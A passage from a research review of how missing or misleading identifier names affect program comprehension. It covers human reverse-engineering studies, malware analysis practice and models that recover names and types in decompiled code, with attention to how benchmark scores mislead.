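| Original | 29 of 67 (43%) | 24 of 64 (38%) |
| Meaningless | 10 of 47 (21%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| Misleading | 16 of 61 (26%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Python readers were more likely to guess when they saw the original names, whereas with meaningless names they had to follow the code step by step. In one task, students who saw the original names often got the text of the answer right but missed that the function would return it as a list. Students did better when a placeholder replaced `letter`.

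Chance is another possible explanation. A simple statistical test suggests that a gap as large as the one observed between original and meaningless names would arise by chance nearly one time in ten in Python and about one time in seventy in JavaScript. The test ignores that each student answered several questions. Nguyen and colleagues say more testing is needed to confirm which gaps are reliable.

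The response times give their explanation some support. Students took about 140 seconds on average with the original code and roughly a minute longer with the altered versions. With misleading names, correct answers took longer than wrong ones in both languages, which fits the idea that hasty readers trusted the names and careful ones checked them.

Nguyen and colleagues also scrambled the control flow, the order in which the program's steps run. This reduced accuracy to 34%, a larger drop than renaming caused, whereas renaming had seemed the greater obstacle in the Java applications. Both the scrambling techniques and the tasks differed, which may explain the conflicting results. Tangled jumps make it harder to predict the output of a ten-line function because the reader has to trace every step. To find the lap counter in 1,000 lines, a reader first has to decide what to read, and names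 may be most useful for that.

### How rarely programmers choose the same name

Experiments on name quality need some idea of what a good name is, and programmers don't agree on one. Feitelson and colleagues found that two developers are unlikely to choose exactly the same name for the same variable.

A tool that named variables as well as an experienced colleague would still score badly if researchers counted only exact matches with the original names. Similarly, two readers may have reached the same conclusion about `f17` even if one calls it `stock_value` and the other calls it `inventory_total`.

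### Predicted names in decompiled code

The experiments so far mostly start with good names and remove them. An analyst with a decompiler starts with placeholders and may add names a tool has predicted. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding predicted names helps, using DIRTY, a trained model that predicts variable names and types for Hex-Rays decompiler output.

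Forty people with reverse-engineering experience took part: 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person. Each worked on four functions of at most 50 lines from widely used open-source software. One function looked up an array element by its key, another joined two file paths with exactly one separator between them, a third visited every node of a tree, and the last copied a block of data and, if instructed, negated it as a binary number. Each participant saw each function either as plain Hex-Rays output or with DIRTY's names and types, chosen at random each time. Participants answered two questions per function, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line or which argument served a certain purpose.

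Overall, the annotations made no significant difference to correctness or response time. In the model Yang and colleagues fitted to 273 answers, the odds of a correct answer were 7% lower with annotations, and the reported standard error implies a range from about 40% lower to 45% higher. Participants with annotations took an average of 26 seconds longer per question. These results are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but they make it unlikely that predicted names of this quality transform an analyst's work.

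The average also hides large differences between questions. One question asked participants to match the three arguments of the tree function, `postorder`, to their roles: a tree, a function to call on each node, and some extra data to pass along. In the plain version, the second argument's type shows that it is a function. DIRTY named this argument `e` and gave it an uninformative type, then named the third argument `cmp` and gave it a type for comparison functions. Predicting a function was reasonable, since one of the arguments was a function, but DIRTY applied the prediction to the wrong one. Almost everyone who saw the plain version answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw the annotations answered incorrectly. A gap of this size would occur by chance about one time in a hundred.

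Besides adding a bad name here, DIRTY had overwritten a correct type that the conventional decompiler had worked out from the binary. The evidence was still in the function body, where the code calls `e`, and many participants who answered correctly said they had looked there. Those who answered incorrectly had mostly relied on the labels. One of them wrote, "The main giveaway is the naming." Across all four functions, participants who answered incorrectly tended to rate DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did.

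On one question about the array function, participants with annotations took over three and a half minutes longer to reach the right answer. Yang and colleagues suspect that two of the labels caused the delay. DIRTY had named a variable `ret`, which programmers normally use for a function's return value, but this function never returns it. It had also labelled a field `size` when the field held the address of an array. The code without annotations showed only an address plus eight bytes, which experienced reverse engineers recognize as access to a field in a record.

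Annotations seem to have helped with other functions. On the path-joining function, participants with annotations did better than those without and took about as long, even though DIRTY had wrongly labelled a text buffer as a network connection. The questions were about another argument, which it had correctly labelled as a string. On the function that copied data, participants with annotations were also more often right and faster on average. Yet many of them complained that the types had hindered or prevented their understanding, while nobody who saw the plain version complained about types.

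Participants clearly preferred DIRTY's names to the decompiler's placeholders but had no significant preference for its types. Their ratings of the names did not correlate significantly with correct answers, so analysts' preference for a naming tool is poor evidence that it makes them more accurate.

In the listings that Yang and colleagues print, both versions keep the function's original name, so even a reader of the plain code could see that it was called `buffer_append_path_len`. That name is a much stronger beacon than anything in `f17`. No group saw the original variable names. The experiment therefore can't show how much accurate names would have helped, only that these predicted ones made no clear difference overall.

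### Similarity to the original and understanding

Developers of name-recovery tools usually score them by how closely the predicted names resemble the originals, assuming that closer names make the code easier to read. Yang and colleagues checked this assumption with several measures. Jaccard similarity counts the short character sequences that two names share, and BLEU, a machine translation measure, also looks for overlapping sequences. BERTScore and VarCLR use trained models to compare meanings, which helps with pairs like `size` and `length` that look different but mean nearly the same. Twelve expert programmers also rated the similarity.

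People mostly took longer to answer where the predicted names were closer to the originals, although the assumption implies that they should have been faster and more accurate. The correlation with time was 0.52 for Jaccard similarity and 0.26 for both BLEU and the experts' ratings of variable names, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with correct answers was positive for BERTScore (0.23) but negative for Jaccard similarity (−0.22) and the experts' ratings (−0.12), while BLEU's was too small to be significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that the usual measures don't reliably predict comprehension.

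The small number of functions probably explains why some of these figures make it look as if better names make code harder to understand. The participants gave many answers, but about only four functions, and Yang and colleagues calculated most of the similarity scores for whole functions. If the function with the closest names also happened to have the hardest questions, similarity would look harmful. BLEU and VarCLR have the same correlation with time to four decimal places, presumably because they rank the four functions in the same order. The results are a good reason to distrust a similarity score as proof that a tool helps people, but they are much weaker evidence of how closer names affect comprehension.

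Yang and colleagues' way of testing readers would also work for a synthesized program, whereas a similarity score would not. A researcher could show people the code with and without assigned names, ask questions about it and see whether the names improved the answers. The questions would have to include cases where an intuitive name misleads readers, as in `postorder`, because a test of only easy cases would miss the main danger.

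### From short human functions to synthesized programs

Apart from the two Java applications, nearly all of this evidence comes from functions that fit on one screen. Missing names could be a bigger problem in longer programs, because the reader has more unnamed items to keep in mind. Hofmeister and colleagues expect this, but they also point out that developers may quickly memorize abbreviations that recur. Similarly, a reader who works out that `f3` adds up results can rename it everywhere, and in a program built from a learned library, a single good name might help in dozens of places.

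People wrote all the functions in these experiments. Many were textbook algorithms or everyday operations, which a programmer may recognize from the arrangement of loops and tests even without names. Automated search may produce code that does the same work but is arranged in a way no programmer would choose, so readers would lose this help too. None of these experiments varied the origin of the code, so they can't show whether missing names hinder readers more when the code comes from a search. Researchers could test this by giving people human-written and synthesized programs for the same specification, each with and without informative names.

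Most of the tasks also concern behaviour. A student can predict the output of a function, and a developer can often find an error in it, without knowing what the numbers represent. Someone could answer every such question about `f9` correctly and have no idea whether it deals with stock or wages. Lawrie and colleagues did ask participants to describe a function's purpose, but the purpose of a textbook algorithm such as binary search is more or less its behaviour.

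The readers in all these experiments were people. A language model doesn't have to scroll back to a comment to remember what `b` means, so some of the difficulties people face may not apply to it. But it has learned from code in which names match structure, so it may rely on names at least as heavily as a person does. Measuring that reliance requires testing models on code with renamed identifiers.

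## How analysts work and what the work costs

The experiments on names mostly gave people a short function and a question about it. A working reverse engineer has a whole program and must find out which functions matter before reading any closely. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) studied how 16 practitioners with at least three years' experience do this. Each chose a program they had recently analysed, such as malware or a router's built-in software, and demonstrated the work while an interviewer asked about their decisions. Three used practice programs because their own work was confidential.

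### From overview to experiment

None of the 16 analysts knew how their program was organized when they began, although seven had a hunch from earlier work about what it did. For an initial overview, fifteen listed the program's text strings and its calls to libraries and the operating system, and seven ran the program. One analyst was studying an application whose free version had limited features. A pop-up message mentioned the limits, so he searched the disassembled code for the message's text, expecting to find the licence check nearby.

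The overview produces a list of promising places, which the analyst then scans for beacons. Votipka and colleagues describe a malware analyst looking at a function from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He recognized three strings as addresses of well-known websites, saw calls that open a connection, and noticed that the function returned a non-zero value if a connection worked. He concluded that the malware was checking whether it had internet access. He had seen other malware do this, so he didn't need to trace every line.

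After scanning, the analyst has specific guesses to test. Thirteen of the 16 analysts tested theirs by running the code under chosen conditions, usually in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory. Others compared the code with a second implementation. One analyst suspected that a function performed Blowfish, a published encryption method, so he downloaded an open-source version and ran both on a file of zeros. If the outputs differed, either he had guessed wrong or someone had modified the method. After such tests, analysts return to scanning with better questions.

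Analysts do most of their reading in the first two phases and most of their running of the program in the last. They rarely read line by line. Nine practitioners sometimes did, either because the passage was short or because the program was hard to run, as with one from a cheap camera. Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way. In a card-game program, one analyst began reading a short function carefully, noticed that it counted from 0 to 51, realized that it was setting up a deck of cards and returned to the function that had called it.

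Fourteen of the 16 analysts renamed variables as they worked. One explained that a call to an address such as `40F880` meant nothing to him until he renamed it "read file". Analysts rename things partly as notes to themselves, so they don't have to work out the same function again at the next call.

The practitioners demonstrated work they had already finished, so they may have left out some wrong turns, although the interviewer encouraged them to include these. The numbers also depend on what people mentioned in an interview of about 70 minutes. They describe a range of methods well, but they can't show which work best.

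### What experts skip

*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) measured behaviour more directly. In the study, 72 people analysed two stripped binaries on a website that blurred everything except the block of instructions under the mouse pointer. A block is a run of instructions with no jumps into or out of its middle. Participants could see text strings and the names of library calls, but had no decompiler and couldn't run the code. They had to work out what would make each program print "Success!!". The first was a small server that printed it after three connections. The second printed it when given the letter `s` and a sorted list of at least four numbers.

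The 33 participants classed as experts took an average of 92 minutes on the two programs, and the 39 novices took 340. This comparison is partly circular because Mantovani and colleagues used solving time to form the groups, counting anyone who needed more than 172 minutes as a novice. It is fairer to group participants by how often they said they reverse engineered binaries. Those who chose the lowest of four frequencies averaged 301 minutes, the next two groups averaged 233 and 86, and the three people who chose the highest averaged 40.

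Experts left more of the code unread than novices did. Of the 155 blocks in the two programs, 94 were needed for the answers. The median expert never looked at 24 blocks, compared with six for the median novice. Experts also dismissed 22% of blocks after a single glance of less than two seconds, while novices dismissed 7% that way. But skipping explains only part of the experts' advantage. In the second program, both groups spent between 8% and 9% of their time on irrelevant functions, and experts were roughly three to five times as fast on the functions everyone needed. One of the largest gaps was on a routine that checked whether its input was a number, which experts had presumably seen many times.

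Few experts surveyed the code before reading it closely. Only 36% had looked at 70% of the blocks by the time they were 30% of the way through, and the five fastest moved through the program at a steady pace. This may still be consistent with the overview phase that Votipka and colleagues describe, which consists largely of listing strings and calls. That takes little time and doesn't require opening the functions. A program with about 200 lines of source may also be too short to need a survey.

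Mantovani and colleagues found no significant relationship between performance and how often people renamed functions and variables or wrote comments. They suspect that renaming and commenting matter more in larger programs and when several people share the work. Their result suggests that a skilled reader can keep a few dozen meanings in mind without writing them down, but it doesn't show that someone could do the same with several hundred learned functions.

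A study of hardware is a closer match for code that never had names. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2020), eight trained students worked on a circuit described only as 4,653 components and their connections, with no component names or module boundaries. They had to find and disable a watermark, a hidden feature that lets a designer prove that someone has copied the circuit. Only 54 of the components, about 1%, were relevant.

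The students had the paper that described the watermarking scheme, so they knew what kind of structure to look for and could write scripts to find it. Missing names are less of an obstacle when the reader has a description of the target. A reader who suspects that a synthesized program contains a sorting routine could search for it in much the same way, but would have no such description when trying to work out what `f17` is for.

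### A malware analysis from start to finish

The circuit task also had a narrow goal, which Becker and colleagues say is usual for large circuits. Malware analysts tend to have narrow goals too. *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 professional analysts at 18 companies and lists a main objective for 20 of them. Eight aimed to extract malicious behaviour, such as the files a program changes or the servers it contacts. Seven aimed to track attackers' tactics, two to sort samples into families of related malware, two to write reports for clients or colleagues, and one to decide what to block.

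What an analyst needs to find out depends on the objective. To block a piece of malware, an analyst needs its hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file) and the internet addresses it uses. Someone who tracks tactics needs to know much more about how the attack works, but can still ignore unrelated code. One analyst said his reports ranged from a basic triage to a full account of the sample, depending on what was wanted.

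The following example is invented, but its steps follow the practices described by Yong Wong and colleagues and by Votipka and colleagues. A company's mail filter has held back an attachment, and the security team wants to know whether it is harmful and which addresses the firewall should block.

1. **Triage.** The analyst calculates the file's hash and looks it up in a database of known malware. A match could end the work here, but there is none. A list of the file's text strings includes one unfamiliar web address.
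2. **Running the sample in isolation.** The analyst runs the file in a sandbox, a closed-off system that records what a program does. The program copies itself into the folder of programs that start with the computer and contacts the web address. The analyst now has good reason to block the file, but doesn't know whether it would try other addresses if the first one failed.
3. **Finding beacons.** In a disassembler, the analyst looks for the system call that opens a network connection. Three functions use it, and one of them also refers to a table of data.
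4. **Reading selected functions.** That function, `sub_4017`, goes through four entries in the table until a connection succeeds. To test this reading, the analyst runs the sample again with the first address blocked, and the program contacts the second.
5. **Stopping.** The analyst renames the function `try_next_server`, sends the hash and the four addresses to the firewall team and closes the file. Several hundred other functions keep their placeholder names.

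If someone later asks which documents the program copied, the analyst can reopen the file and start from the functions that read from the disk. The analyst can therefore answer the first request well without understanding the whole program, and may never give most of its functions a meaningful name.

Most of the analysts interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues began by running the sample or taking a limited look at the file, and some moved on to detailed reading later. The practitioners in the earlier interviews relied more on reading at the start. The difference probably has a lot to do with what each group was trying to find out. Someone who needs to know which servers a program contacts can often find out in minutes by running it, whereas someone looking for a security hole has to consider inputs nobody has tried yet. Yong Wong and colleagues also found that complex samples were more likely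 to require both running and reading.

### What the work costs

Researchers have timed only a few kinds of reverse engineering, mostly on small programs. The shortest tasks in the table come from an experiment by Yakdan and colleagues, which Votipka and colleagues cite.

| Task | Who did it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Answering common malware-analysis questions about decompiled snippets of under 150 lines | Participants in the experiment by Yakdan and colleagues | 39 minutes on average |
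| Finding the right input for two stripped binaries, 353 lines of source in all | Experts in the study by Mantovani and colleagues | 92 minutes on average |
| The same two binaries | Novices in the same study | 340 minutes on average |
| Analysing a program of the practitioner's own choice | Practitioners interviewed by Votipka and colleagues | From several hours to weeks, by their own account |

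Mantovani and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.3, between the length of a block and the total time people spent on it, so these figures don't give a reliable time per line. Both groups spent nearly a fifth of their time on blocks that prepare the values passed to a function. Readers of assembly code have to piece these values together from registers and memory. A synthesized program shows them in the call itself, so its readers don't need to do this part of the 92 minutes' work.

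The form of the code can also considerably change how much effort the work takes. Yakdan and colleagues built DREAM++, a decompiler that rewrites its output in simple ways to make it easier to read. Votipka and colleagues report that both students and professionals were significantly better at reverse engineering malware when they used it.

### Rebuilding source code exactly

Answering one question about a program takes less work than accounting for every instruction in it. *Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) describes a 24-hour online contest built around the larger task. Competitors received 23 small programs in five languages and tried to write source code that would compile to exactly the same instructions. A web tool compiled each attempt and highlighted the instructions that differed.

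In total, 188 people submitted 35,530 versions. About three quarters compiled, 8,400 passed the tests of the program's behaviour, and 329 matched the original perfectly, counting at most one match per team for each program. Ninety-one people produced at least one perfect match. The two leading teams matched all but one of the programs, which together came to fewer than 1,500 lines of source. People can therefore reconstruct small programs completely, at least when they know which compiler was used and can see its output after every change.

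The competitors usually began with an outline of the whole program, then worked on one function at a time. The average edit changed only about five lines. Burk and colleagues treat each submission as a hypothesis about the original, which the comparison supports or contradicts. Most changes to variable names came late, once people better understood what the variables were for, but the binaries did contain function names, which gave some hints about what each function did.

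Much of the effort went into details that don't affect behaviour. Most successful competitors passed all the tests well before their final submission. On average, they took 60% of their time to reach that point and spent the rest getting the compiler to produce the right instructions. Burk and colleagues call this "fighting the compiler", and it took a larger share of the time in Go and Rust than in C++ or Swift.

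Still, the exact comparison can show that a program lacks an idea in the source even though it passes every test. Nobody matched a Go program that draws a Julia set, a fractal defined with complex numbers. The second-placed team passed every test using ordinary decimal numbers and didn't realize that the author had used Go's built-in type for complex numbers.

Volunteers who reconstruct the source of old console games work to the same standard, which they call matching decompilation. Language models are now used in this work too. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, from the newsletter gambiconf, describes a system tried on 60 functions. A conventional tool, m2c, writes a first draft, which the system compiles and compares with the original. If they differ, another tool tries many small rearrangements of the code. If none of these match, an agent based on the language model Claude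 takes over. The exact comparison suits a language model because plausible code that behaves differently will fail it.

Two programs with identical bytes behave identically under the same conditions, so a perfect match needs no further test of behaviour. However, it does not show that the names are right. If someone reconstructs `stock_value` but calls its fields `hourly_wage` and `hours`, the binary is still the same after compilation and stripping. Some competitors in the contest even renamed Go variables in the hope that the compiler would assign registers differently.

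### Automated malware analysis

Some companies now automate part of the analyst's work. Microsoft's Project Ire uses language models and reverse-engineering tools to decide whether a file is malicious. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports results on public collections of Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. Of the files the system flagged, 98% were malicious (a precision of 0.98), and it flagged 83% of all the malicious files (a recall of 0.83). It also wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless files, according to The Hacker News (2025).

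The second test used about 4,000 files that other automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for an expert. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Project Ire's precision fell to 0.89 and its recall to 0.26, and that it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files. These rounded figures imply that the collection contained roughly 2,200 malicious files. Project Ire would have caught about 580 of them and missed more than 1,600, while raising about 70 false alarms. Microsoft called the performance moderate. The Hacker News confuses precision with recall when it describes the same result as correctly identifying nearly nine out of ten malicious files.

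Precision also depends on how common malware is in the collection, and here more than half of the files were malicious. If only one file in a hundred were, the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce about 15 false alarms for every piece of malware caught, and precision would drop to around 6%. The precision of 0.89 therefore doesn't apply to ordinary files on people's computers, most of which are harmless.

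Microsoft says that Project Ire was the first of its reverse engineers, "human or machine", to build a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular malware sample. The sample came from an advanced persistent threat, a skilled attacker who seeks long-term access. The system can therefore sometimes produce evidence that security staff will act on. Microsoft planned to use the prototype in its Defender security software under the name Binary Analyzer.

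A verdict on a file is a limited answer, like most answers human analysts give. A system can be right that a program is malicious and wrong about how it works, so even perfect precision and recall wouldn't show how well it explains code. The fall in recall on the harder files isn't evidence about the effect of missing names, because other software had already failed on those files and could have failed for many reasons.

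The wider research is hard to interpret for other reasons. Hu and colleagues, who reviewed 48 papers published up to July 2026, call reverse engineering with language models immature and point to models that invent details and results that others struggle to reproduce. The studies also differ in how much a human analyst helped, so it is hard to tell what the models could have done alone. Because peer review takes time, the papers will mostly cover models older than the best now available.

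### The cues a synthesized program keeps

Votipka and colleagues counted how many of the 16 practitioners they studied used each kind of cue while scanning code. We can use their list to estimate how much of an analyst's usual evidence would remain in a program found by search.

| Cue | Practitioners who used it | In a typical synthesized program |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to libraries and the operating system | 15 | Named built-in operations, such as `fold` |
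| Text strings | 15 | Often none |
| Patterns of loops and branches | 13 | Present, though perhaps in unfamiliar forms |
| Constants | 11 | Present, but the search may have chosen them only to fit the examples |
| Variable names | 11 | Placeholders |
| The compiler's choice of instructions | 8 | None in source code |
| Position in the program's flow | 6 | Present |
| Declared types of arguments and results | 5 | Present in some languages |

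The code still has named operations, but they may be weaker beacons than the calls in a binary. A call that opens a network connection or deletes a file links the code to something outside the program. `fold` shows only how the program goes through a list, and could appear in almost any calculation. Operations from a search language made for one field are more helpful. If they place transistors, for example, the reader at least knows the program concerns circuits.

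Constants may also be less useful in synthesized code. Seven practitioners searched online for unusual constants or strings, because some algorithms contain numbers that identify them immediately. But a synthesizer might set a threshold to 37 because that value separates the examples correctly, and searching for 37 online wouldn't reveal the reason. Synthesized code may also lack error messages, since synthesis doesn't require explanations for a user.

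Running the code, however, is usually easier than running a binary. `f9` doesn't touch files or networks, so it needs no sandbox, and its inputs and outputs are visible. Given the record (7, 3, 4), it returns 12. Changing the 7 makes no difference, and changing the 4 to −4 gives 0. These runs suggest that `f9` ignores the first field and multiplies the other two unless the last is negative, and a quick look at the code confirms this. An analyst of synthesized code might therefore start with experiments, since an overview of strings and calls would reveal so little.

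Some habits that save time on human code could mislead someone reading machine-generated code. One practitioner saw what looked like an infinite loop in decompiled code and blamed the decompiler, because "in programming, no one does anything all that odd". A search may well produce odd code if that improves the score. Another practitioner avoids any function called from a hundred places, assuming it is a routine check added by the compiler. In a learned library, a function with a hundred callers is probably the first one to understand, because the system created it to replace a fragment that kept recurring.

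The reader's goal also affects how much of the analysts' efficiency carries over. A shopkeeper who asks whether returned goods will reduce the total can get an answer from `f9` alone, without naming the rest of the library. Someone who wants to give every function a good name has to read the whole library, whereas the students with the circuit could skip the 99% that was irrelevant to their task.

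## How well models recover names and types

Analysts rename functions one at a time, as they work out what each one does. A trained model can suggest names for all of a program's placeholders, including those in functions that nobody has time to read. To train one, researchers need many examples of placeholders paired with the correct names. They can make these examples by compiling public source code, which contains the programmers' names.

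### From placeholder to predicted name

Lacomis and colleagues trained DIRE, their 2019 model, on C programs from GitHub. They compiled each program with debugging information and decompiled it to get code with the programmer's variable names. Then they stripped the debugging information and decompiled the program again to get code with placeholders. To make a training example, they had to match the placeholders to the names.

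The two versions often differ in more than names, because a decompiler also uses debugging information to choose types and loops. In one example, the same instructions became a `for` loop with the variables `i` and `z` in one version and a `while` loop with `v1` and `v2` in the other. An earlier method that paired variables by rules of thumb got only 72.8% of the pairs right. Lacomis and colleagues instead used the addresses of the machine instructions that use each variable, since these stay the same in both versions. The variable `v1` goes through the process as follows:

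1. In the stripped version, the instructions at addresses 492, 49E, 4A1 and 4A5 use `v1`. They set it to zero, add it to another variable, increase it by one and compare it with 9.
2. In the version with debugging information, instructions at the same four addresses use `i`, while `z` appears only at 49E. So `v1` must be `i`.
3. The function containing `v1` becomes a training example, with `i` as the correct answer.
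4. After training on about a million functions, the model receives new code. It combines information from every place where a placeholder occurs and predicts a name in pieces, such as `dest` followed by `Addr`.

In one test function, DIRE predicted `fd`, `size` and `buf` for three variables the programmer had called `fd`, `size` and `ret`. The function calls `mmap`, a system routine that makes a file's contents available in memory, and a variable's place in that call is a strong clue to its role. The function's name, still `file_mmap` in the printed example, was another clue, since Lacomis and colleagues designed the model to connect a function's name with the variables inside it. A program whose functions have names like `f17` offers neither clue.

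### Familiar functions and new ones

DIRE predicted the exact name the programmer had chosen for 74.3% of variables. But many of the test functions were also in the training data, mainly because different programs contain the same library code. DIRE got 85.5% of names right in functions whose whole body was in the training data, and 35.3% in the others. These figures and the overall score imply that more than three quarters of the test variables came from functions in the training data.

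DIRTY, the model that Yang and colleagues later tested on people, shows a similar gap. According to *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), it matched 66.4% of names overall but only 36.9% in functions that were not in its training data. It also predicted 89.9% of types correctly in functions that were in its training data and 56.4% in those that were not. In *Revisiting Deep Learning for Variable Type Recovery* (2023), Cao and Leach retrained DIRTY on output from Ghidra instead of Hex-Rays and found similar accuracy for types.

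Types probably hold up better than names on new code because the binary contains some evidence about them. Without the layout of variables in memory, DIRTY's accuracy on types fell by 6.5 percentage points in new functions but by only 1.5 points in familiar ones. This evidence seems to matter most when the model can't repeat an answer from training. But DIRTY can choose only from a fixed list of 48,888 types in its training data, so it can't correctly predict a type that first appears in the program it is analyzing.

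A third tool, VarBERT, predicts variable names in decompiled code. Won, Ma and Jin (2026) report in *REBENCH* that its developers used the collection of functions made for DIRE and counted exact matches, as the developers of DIRE and DIRTY did. These tools belong to an earlier stage of the research. DIRTY has 167 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), far fewer than the language models researchers now use for the same work.

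Overlap between training and test functions can make an overall score almost meaningless. The DIRTY paper reports results for DIRE trained and tested on both DIRE's own collection of functions and DIRTY's. Overall accuracy was 72.8% on DIRE's collection and 57.5% on DIRTY's, but accuracy on new functions hardly changed, at 33.5% and 31.8%.

Lacomis and colleagues defend including familiar functions in the test because analysts often meet binaries that contain well-known libraries. The higher figure is relevant to those analysts, but the lower one is a closer guide to performance on novel functions, and even that is probably too optimistic. A function counted as new unless its entire body matched one in the training data, so a copy with one changed constant could count as new. People also wrote all the new functions, and code produced by a search doesn't follow human coding habits.

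### Scoring a name that is nearly right

Suppose a programmer used `klen` for the length of a key, and one model predicts `length` while another predicts `index`. Exact matching counts both as wrong, although `length` would help a reader and `index` could mislead them.

Lacomis and colleagues also report a character error rate, the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one name into the other, divided by the length of the original name. Changing `klen` to `length` takes four edits: deleting the `k` and adding `g`, `t` and `h`. Changing `klen` to `index` also takes four, three substitutions and one insertion. Since `klen` has four letters, both predictions have an error rate of 100%, so this measure is no better than exact matching at telling them apart.

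Won and colleagues compare meanings instead. They split each name into words and use a tool called CodeWordNet to judge whether the words are related, so that `mem` can count as `memory`. The score has two ingredients: precision, the share of predicted words that are right, and recall, the share of the original's words that the prediction covers. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

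If the tool splits `klen` into `k` and `len` and accepts `length` for `len`, the prediction `length` has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 score is 0.67. The prediction `index` scores zero. The more helpful name therefore ranks higher, but if the tool treats `klen` as one unknown word, both predictions score zero.

The method can also score predictions too high. In an example from Won and colleagues, the original name is `extract_trim_name` and the prediction is `get_file_name`. They accept `get` for `extract`, match `name` with `name` and count `trim` as missing. They don't count the wrong word `file` as an error, so precision is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Counting it would lower precision to two thirds and F1 to 0.67.

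Some credit for near misses is still necessary. Feitelson and colleagues, cited by Won and colleagues, found that two developers have only a 6.9% chance of choosing the same name for the same function. DIRE's higher figure of 35.3% on new functions is for variable names, many of which are short and conventional. When the programmer had written `len`, DIRE predicted `len` 60% of the time. For `new_node`, its most frequent prediction was `node`, a reasonable answer that exact matching counts as a failure.

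### Recovering the structure before the names

A model given raw decompiler output has to repair the structure and choose names at the same time. *SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits these jobs between two language models. One produces the "skeleton", which is source code with proper loops and data structures but placeholders for names. The other replaces the placeholders with names, which the paper calls the "skin".

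In one example, the decompiler's code reads a value with `*(uint8_t *)(v5 + 1)`, which gives only an address and a size. In the skeleton, this becomes `var3->field2->field3`, a field inside a record that belongs to another record. The naming model should then produce something like `entry->key->obj.marker`, which is what the programmer wrote.

Tan and colleagues write *u* for the decompiler's output, *i* for the skeleton and *s* for the finished source code, and justify the division with this approximation:

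P(s | u) ≈ Σᵢ P(s | i) × P(i | u)

The sum runs over all possible skeletons. An exact formula would use P(s | i, u) instead of P(s | i), because the decompiler's output might still contain clues to the names. Tan and colleagues assume that the output adds almost nothing once the structure is clean.

Both models first learn from examples and then go through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The structure model gets no reward if its code doesn't compile. If it does, the reward is 1 plus the overlap between its placeholders and the correct ones, which is the number the two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one set. With eight shared placeholders out of ten in total, the reward would be 1.8. The naming model's reward depends on how similar its finished code is to the original source. A separate model turns each version into a list of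 numbers that represents its meaning, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A synonym should therefore reduce the reward less than an unrelated word would. Neither reward involves running the code, so a separate test is needed to check whether it still behaves like the original.

The naming model's task is very close to the one `f17` poses, because a synthesized program already consists of clean structure and placeholders. But a skeleton made from human code keeps more clues. Tan and colleagues leave the names of standard types and library functions in place, since these also appear in the decompiler's output. Their example function, which allocates memory, still contains the call to `malloc`, the standard C routine for obtaining memory. The naming model called two fields `available` and `state`, which the programmer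 had named `free` and `alloc`. `available` is close to the original, but `state` is much vaguer, since almost any record holds some state.

Tan and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, grade the names from 1 to 5. SK2Decompile averaged 4.24 and 4.12 on two collections of short programming exercises, but only 2.42 and 3.06 on two collections of real-world code. GPT-5-mini's own decompilations received almost the same grades. A language model's grades are weak evidence of how good names are, and GPT-5-mini was also grading its own output. Still, the drop on real-world code is much larger than the difference between the two systems. One likely reason is that an exercise is usually a self-contained task with a familiar name, whereas a function from a real project may make sense only alongside the rest of the code. `f3`, which adds up results, is like the exercises, and `f9` is more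 like the real-world code.

### A common test for language models

Studies of name recovery use such different data and scoring that their results are hard to compare. Won and colleagues cite AsmDepictor, a tool that scored 0.715 on its developers' own data but at most 0.351 in another team's comparison. They built REBENCH to test every model on the same functions, with the same instructions and scoring.

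The benchmark draws on 96 open-source projects in C and C++. Won and colleagues compiled these for four processor types at four optimization levels, and removed duplicate functions so that the same function would be less likely to appear in both training and testing. They also left out functions shorter than about ten lines, many of which do little more than call a library.

REBENCH gives models code decompiled from stripped binaries, which have no debugging information. Some earlier studies used binaries that still had this information and hid only the names. That makes the task too easy, because debugging information also preserves the structure of records. In an example from the paper, a record with three fields stays in one piece when the decompiler has this information, but becomes three unrelated variables when it doesn't. To find the correct answers, REBENCH uses the version with debugging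 information to record which name and type belong to each byte of a function's local memory, then looks up the bytes that each placeholder occupies.

The test may be harder than real reverse engineering in one respect. The names of shared library functions usually survive stripping, but the paper's worked example replaces even `printf` and `scanf`, two standard C functions, with `FUNC2` and `FUNC3`.

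Won and colleagues trained seven open language models further on 160,000 of these functions and tested them on 40,000. The table gives the highest F1 score any of the seven achieved on decompiled code at any optimization level.

| Processor type | Function names | Variable names | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86 (32-bit PCs) | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| x64 (64-bit PCs) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| ARM, 32-bit | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
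| MIPS, 32-bit | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Most of the individual scores were below 0.1. MIPS was usually the hardest, and Won and colleagues suggest that public training data contain less code for ARM and MIPS than for x86 and x64. That difference can't explain why function names scored more than twice as high on x86 as on x64. When the models worked from assembly code instead, the best score was slightly higher on x64. Optimization also lowered the best score for variable names on x64, from 0.21 to 0.065 or less.

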